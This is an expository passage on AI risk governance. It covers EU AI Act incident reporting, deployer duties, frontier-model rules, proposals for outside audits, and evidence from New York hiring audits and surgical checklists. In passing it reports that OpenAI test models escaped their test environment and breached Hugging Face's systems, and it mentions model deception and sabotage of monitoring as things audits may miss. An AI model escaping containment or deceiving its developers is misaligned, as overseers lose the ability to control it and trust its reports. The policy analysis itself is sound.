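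The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires the provider to manage risk continuously throughout the system's lifecycle. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in intended use, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and update the assessment with what it learns from monitoring after release. It must judge the residual risk acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall. As in ISO 14971, the provider reduces risk through design first and through information for users last. It must also choose its metrics and probability thresholds before testing.

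Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. A provider could therefore leave out a hazard caused by a pharmacy's staff rota, but an assessor should include it.

The provider records all this in technical documentation, which must show that the system complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The documentation includes a plan for monitoring the system after sale. Under *Article 72*, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. According to *Recital 155*, the purpose is to let providers improve their systems, correct faults in time, and deal with risks from systems that keep learning.

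Providers must also report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. *Article 73*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a report as soon as the provider has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

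The provider must then investigate without delay. Until it has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The pharmacy's team should therefore switch off the faulty function and save a complete copy of the system before repairing anything.

### When do these duties begin?

The EU postponed most of its requirements for high-risk AI systems in July 2026, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, instead of August 2026, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, instead of August 2027.

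The date for incident reports is less clear. The amendment postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set their main requirements, but it did not change the date for Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. In *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice with a draft reporting template, the European Commission expected the reporting duty to apply from August 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, so it has little to apply to until the rules defining those systems take effect. Reporting will most likely become compulsory on the two later dates, though a cautious company would start earlier.

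Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit was sold in time, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. This gives companies a reason to release a system before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes, even if they know how to make it safer. The exemption may not last long for products built on rented language models, since suppliers retire old versions. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

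The European Union also plans to give companies guidance and a template for their monitoring plans, but these aren't due until 2 September 2027, only three months before the first deadline.

If the pharmacy chain opened branches in Ireland, its lawyers would first have to decide whether the assistant is high-risk under the AI Act. None of the Act's listed uses obviously covers questions about medicines. But the assistant checks medicines against a customer's own record, which could make it a medical device. If it is one, and the medical device rules require an outside body to assess it, it would be high-risk from August 2028. The chain would then report deaths and injuries under the medical device rules and use the AI Act's procedure only for breaches of fundamental rights.

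If the assistant isn't a medical device, the chain's main duty under the Act would probably be to tell customers they are talking to an AI. A program that can order a blood thinner might then face lighter rules than one that sorts CVs. The law sets a minimum, and a system's legal category doesn't show that the system is safe.

### When the maker and the user are different firms

The pharmacy chain is the provider because it built the assistant and offers it under its own name, even though it rents the model. If it had instead bought a finished, high-risk assistant from a software company, the software company would be the provider and the chain would be the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work.

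Under *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws, such as those on data protection, provide otherwise. This could conflict with the chain's plan to delete conversations early. One solution is to log the time, the model version and the order, but not the customer's words.

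Each firm sees only part of what happens:

| Firm | Can see | Usually can't see | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | How it trained, tested and changed the model | What the product is used for in detail, and whether a patient came to harm | Document the model and share what the provider needs |
| Software company (provider) | The product's design, and complaints from all the pharmacies that use it | The model's training data, and what staff do at the counter | Manage risk, monitor, investigate and report serious incidents |
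| Pharmacy chain (deployer) | Customers, complaints, wrong boxes and tired staff | Why the assistant gave a particular answer | Oversee, keep logs, stop using a dangerous system and raise the alarm |

The chain and the software company have to share information quickly, because the ten days for reporting a death can start when the deployer becomes aware of it. If the chain took eight days to tell the software company, the company might have only two left.

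A deployer can become a provider under *Article 25* without meaning to, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A deployer that ignored such a notice would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needed, so deployers should read the terms before building anything.

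A company that supplies a component, such as a model, must agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system on what information and help it will give. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. Since July 2026, a supplier that breaks these rules also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The agreement may be hard to get. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, describes a provider that reaches a model through a cloud company and has no contract with the model's developer. An AI agent may also call an outside search engine, and the search company may not know it has become part of a high-risk system. Schnurr worries that suppliers will refuse to serve high-risk uses if the duty to share information is uncertain or excessive. That is plausible, but the think tank behind the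 paper received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in keeping the duty light.

Punzi and colleagues are more concerned about the people the system affects, such as job applicants and patients. If a provider can't get technical information from the model's developer, the deployer will struggle to oversee the system, and those people bear the consequences. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, also distinguishes companies that fine-tune a model from those that build it into a product, which is useful because either step could introduce a fault.

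### Rules for the most capable models

Since August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models. The National Law Review lists the basic duties, which include writing technical documentation and giving information to companies that build on the model. A model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must also evaluate it, test it against attacks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

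Developers can show how they meet these duties by following the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. One of its commitments concerns who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities. In rough terms, they are:

- oversight, by a committee of the board that supervises how the company manages risk
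- ownership, by the executives whose research or products create the risk
- support and monitoring, by an executive who helps to manage the risk and isn't in charge of those products
- assurance, by internal or outside auditors who check for the board that the arrangements work

Each group also needs enough staff, money, information and computing power. Separating ownership from monitoring would have ruled out Uber's arrangement in Tempe, where one person both ran the tests and managed their safety. The commitment can't ensure that anyone listens to the person who monitors, which is presumably why it also requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture.

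In the United States, the main laws on such models come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report with each new model. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

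The deadlines for reporting incidents differ:

| Rules | Latest first report |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days |
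| New York | 72 hours |

The definitions matter as much as the deadlines. When OpenAI's test models escaped and breached Hugging Face's systems, that would probably have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code, but it is less clear that California's law would cover it. That law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and a model's deception of its developer only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

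Incident reports to California are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. A pharmacy chain could therefore keep using a model for months without learning that its developer had reported a serious incident. The chain's contract should require the supplier to tell it directly, within a fixed number of hours, about any incident that could affect the version it rents.

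## Do these audits work, and does it matter who carries them out?

Even with a good contract, the pharmacy chain would learn about its supplier's model mainly from the supplier. The chain's customers are in a similar position, because the people who assess the assistant work for the company that profits from it. An outside auditor could check both companies' claims, but only with enough access to see what they are doing.

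### Insiders and outsiders

Internal auditors see more than outsiders and can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. Raji and colleagues point out that outside audits tend to happen after release, when the system may already have hurt somebody. Insiders can also recommend changes to the way the company works.

Outsiders who see only a system's outputs can still find serious faults. One such audit, which Raji's team cites, showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But an outsider typing questions into the pharmacy assistant would probably never discover that the chain copies the medical records an hour before the surgery updates them.

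An outsider who depends on the company for money may not be very independent. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to a random group of plants, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the usual system routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Those under the new system reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

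The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show the effect of payment alone. Smoke is also easier to measure than most harm from AI systems. Still, the experiment is unusually good evidence that the same kind of audit can be nearly worthless or quite useful, depending on whom the auditor has to please.

### The frontier auditing proposal

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts should check the safety and security claims of the companies with the most capable models, using information those companies don't publish. They set out eight principles, which in rough terms are:

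- **Risks:** Cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.
- **Whole company:** Examine its computers and decision-making as well as its models.
- **Confidence:** State how sure the auditors are, on a common scale.
- **Access:** Let auditors see enough to judge, under strict security.
- **Monitoring:** Withdraw a conclusion when the facts behind it change.
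- **Independence:** Use experts with no stake in the result.
- **Rigour:** Follow a standard process that another auditor could repeat, but let auditors choose their own tests.
- **Clarity:** Give the board the full report and the public a fair summary.

The principle that audits should cover the whole company exists because an audit can be accurate about one product but misleading about its maker. A company may have a well-guarded public chatbot and a more dangerous research model that only its staff can use. The models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in 2026 were research models like this, so an audit of ChatGPT alone would have missed them.

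The common scale has four levels:

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between paperwork and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
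| 2. Moderate | Several months, with a partial view inside the models, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sloppy work, and selective reporting of test results | Problems in anything the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years, with full access to models, staff and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring equipment, and collusion between several parties |
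| 4. Very high | Continuous, with surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat |

In January 2026, only the first level was achievable. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a minimum for these companies, and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They thought the third and fourth levels might become feasible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

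At the first level, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. They might report that, in three weeks, they found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A newspaper could easily shorten that to "auditors find model safe", so it's important to publish the level next to the conclusion.

To protect independence, the proposal would ban payment that depends on the audit's result, bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, and require a gap before people move between the auditor and the company. It would also limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client. Financial auditors often use a benchmark of 10% or 15%, but Brundage's team suspects the limit may have to be higher for AI because there are so few leading companies. The team also wants an alternative to companies paying their own auditors, an idea the Gujarat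 experiment supports.

Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI models and would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. Their arguments may still be right, but this is a reason to want independent evidence that the audits are worth the money.

The proposal doesn't cover the pharmacy chain because the chain only builds on another company's model. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of such a company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model. The chain could therefore ask its supplier for the latest audit summary and check that it covers the version the chain rents.

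### Cost, secrecy and speed

Companies have reasonable objections to outside audits, including the cost. $600,000 is little to a company that spends billions on computing, but it is a greater burden for a small developer. If audits are voluntary, paying for them also puts careful companies at a financial disadvantage to careless competitors.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. An auditor who can copy a model's weights could leak them, and may later work for a competitor. Other industries have partial solutions. Before a merger, for example, a "clean team" may study both companies' confidential figures in a closed room and take no part in commercial decisions. Software can also let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

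The company's lawyers may worry more about the findings than about leaks, because an injured customer could use a critical report in court.

The third objection is that audits are too slow. A company that changes its product every week can't wait four months for permission each time, and a report on last month's version may already be out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast the thing being checked changes. Auditors would review the company's management once or twice a year, examine each major release, and use software to watch for small changes in between. This is sensible, but nobody has yet agreed on how large a change must be before an earlier conclusion no longer holds.

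### Reviews that have taken place

By December 2025, outsiders had completed a few reviews with some inside access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits at level 1, though some of them work at METR. Other outsiders reviewed OpenAI's safety work for its open-weight model gpt-oss, and OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. Government institutes in the US and UK tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed.

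Most other evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. They usually examined a system only once and seldom looked at how the company made decisions. Developers took part voluntarily and sometimes didn't name their evaluators, so nobody could ask those evaluators what they had been allowed to see.

### Who sets the auditors' standards?

SMACTR has no passing standard, and writing one is difficult when the product keeps changing. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) note in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and create images in less than a year. Early in 2023, programs such as AutoGPT began using language models to carry out multi-step plans. The models' developers hadn't tested for this, because until then the models had only produced text.

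A fixed test can also leak. OpenAI had access to many of the questions and answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics test that outsiders used to compare models. Even if a company never trains on such questions, it can favour the versions of a model that happen to do well on them.

Manheim and colleagues want a permanent, independent board to keep revising audit standards. It would have auditors examine how a company collects data and trains its models, as well as the finished product. It would also promote a culture in which staff take safety seriously. US aviation regulators, for example, ask employees how they see their company's safety culture. The researchers doubt that companies can assess their own safety culture, and warn that internal audits easily become "safety-washing".

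Brundage's team proposes something similar, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron accounting scandal. This "auditor of auditors" would inspect audit firms' work and could take away their accreditation.

The case for a board rests mostly on comparisons with aviation, nuclear power, finance and medicines. Those industries have independent bodies, but they also have strict laws, long experience and customers who stay away after a disaster, so it's hard to tell how much the bodies help. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that industries can capture their regulators and that separate national standards can waste money. A board could at least correct a bad standard faster than a legislature could.

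### New York's audit law

Audits could be said to work if auditors find hazards, if companies act on the findings, or if fewer people come to harm, and each claim needs its own evidence. New York City has the longest public record, because in July 2023 it became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

Under Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on such software to choose between candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law doesn't require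 any particular ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and the law largely lets employers decide whether theirs counts. Two companies could use the same program, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

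In a companion study, several auditors said that other employers had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then chosen not to publish it. That may be rational, because the city can fine an employer at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. That is a share of audits, whereas the earlier study's figure, nine of 386, is a share of ratios, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The earlier reports had about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about half of such reports would contain at least one ratio that low.

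The audits were often poor. At least one auditor tested a tool with scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats real applicants. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose that in the example above, the software also scored 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women, rejecting them all would lower the women's ratio from 0.8 to 0.53, and advancing them all would raise it to 1.2. Those are extreme cases, but Gerchick's team made the milder assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others, and still found that 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

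Employers must also repeat the audit every year, but the researchers could find a 2024 follow-up to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

The city did little to enforce any of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller, who called the enforcement "ineffective". The responsible department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

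The law did change some employers' behaviour. One told the researchers it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that others did the same. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly people chose among them without the software, and no law requires employers to measure that.

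### Do auditors find hazards?

There is fairly good evidence that these audits find faults. The government institutes found faults in models that the developers had already tested, and the face-analysis audit, which was done by outsiders, found a large one. There is much less evidence about which methods find the most faults. The studies of STPA and FMEA described earlier didn't have separate teams apply both methods to the same AI system.

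Question lists and software tools have had slightly more testing. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built *Farsight*, a tool that uses a language model to suggest possible harms while someone designs an AI application. In a study with 42 people who build such applications, participants became better at identifying harms by themselves after using the tool, and found it more useful than existing resources. This is encouraging, because being given ideas might have made people lazier. But the sample was small, and a longer list of possible harms isn't necessarily better. The study also didn't follow real products to see which harms occurred.

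A company can estimate how many hazards its auditors miss by having two teams audit the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards in the pharmacy assistant, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, or two thirds. If its 40 hazards are also two thirds of the total, there are about 60. The teams found 50 between them, so about ten remain. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones. Even so, the estimate would give the chain's board more information than a single list of 40 hazards with no indication of how complete it is.

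### Known risks that nobody acted on

Finding a hazard is of little use if the company launches anyway. Kroll and colleagues argue that somebody often knew about the danger before a major disaster, and that people are wrong to think of such disasters as freak accidents.

Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that launching in such cold weather made a failure more likely. Managers at NASA and its contractor were under pressure to launch, and they went ahead despite the warnings. The shuttle had also flown with signs of damage before, which people had come to see as normal.

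Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, its customers rushed to withdraw their money, and it collapsed.

Kroll and colleagues chose these cases knowing how they ended, which limits what can be concluded from them. Engineers give many warnings, and some launches go well despite them. To learn how often managers are wrong to overrule a warning, someone would have to study the uneventful launches too. The cases do show that a company can have the right information and still not use it.

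The evidence that companies act on audit findings is mixed. Developers fixed the problems that the government institutes found, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own review. But OpenAI had earlier released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and some New York employers apparently paid for audits and withheld the results. Cases where companies acted on findings are also more likely to become public, since a company has little reason to announce that it ignored its auditors.

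According to Kroll and colleagues, one warning sign at an AI company is a safety review that cannot veto a release. They want people who object to a launch to be protected from retaliation and to have real influence on the decision. Manheim and colleagues note that crewed spaceflight programs gave lower-level decision-makers more power to veto when they noticed a problem.

An overcautious reviewer with a veto could delay a product that would help people. One compromise is the power site reliability engineers have to delay new features when a service fails too often. The company's leaders can usually overrule the delay, but the process is deliberately awkward and they must hold a review afterwards.

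The pharmacy chain could let its chief pharmacist stop any release that fails an agreed safety test. The chief executive could overrule the decision only in writing, with a copy to the board. The chief pharmacist's bonus shouldn't depend on the launch date.

### Does harm fall?

No study in this section measured whether an audit of an AI system reduced injuries, discrimination or any other harm. The researchers who studied New York's law concluded that nobody can know whether it has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to see. The best evidence comes from other fields, and surgery is a useful example because hospitals count deaths.

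The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing 3,733 patients from before the hospitals introduced it with 3,955 from afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

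Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to use a checklist and made them report publicly how often they did. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted one. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a fifth in the odds of death to a slight increase, but not with a reduction close to the halving in the first study.

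There are several plausible reasons for the difference:

- The first study had no comparison group, so the hospitals might have improved anyway.
- Its surgical teams knew that researchers were watching, and may have been more careful in other ways.
- Its hospitals received help with introducing the checklist. In Ontario, many staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the boxes were supposed to prompt.
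- Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement.

We can't tell from the studies how much each reason contributed. If staff were only ticking boxes, AI question lists may have the same problem, because they are just as easy to complete without thinking. The Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, so a high completion rate is poor evidence that a safety procedure is working.

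A similar study of AI audits would be difficult because serious harm is rare. Suppose one customer in 10,000 suffers serious harm from an AI system each year, and an audit would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow nearly half a million customers using an audited system for a year, and as many using an unaudited one.

The pharmacy chain is too small for that, but it could study more common events. It could introduce a change the auditors recommended, such as asking about pregnancy before a reorder, in a random half of its branches first, then compare how many dangerous orders reached the packing table in each half after three months. This would show whether the change reduced dangerous orders, though it wouldn't prove that the audit saved a life.
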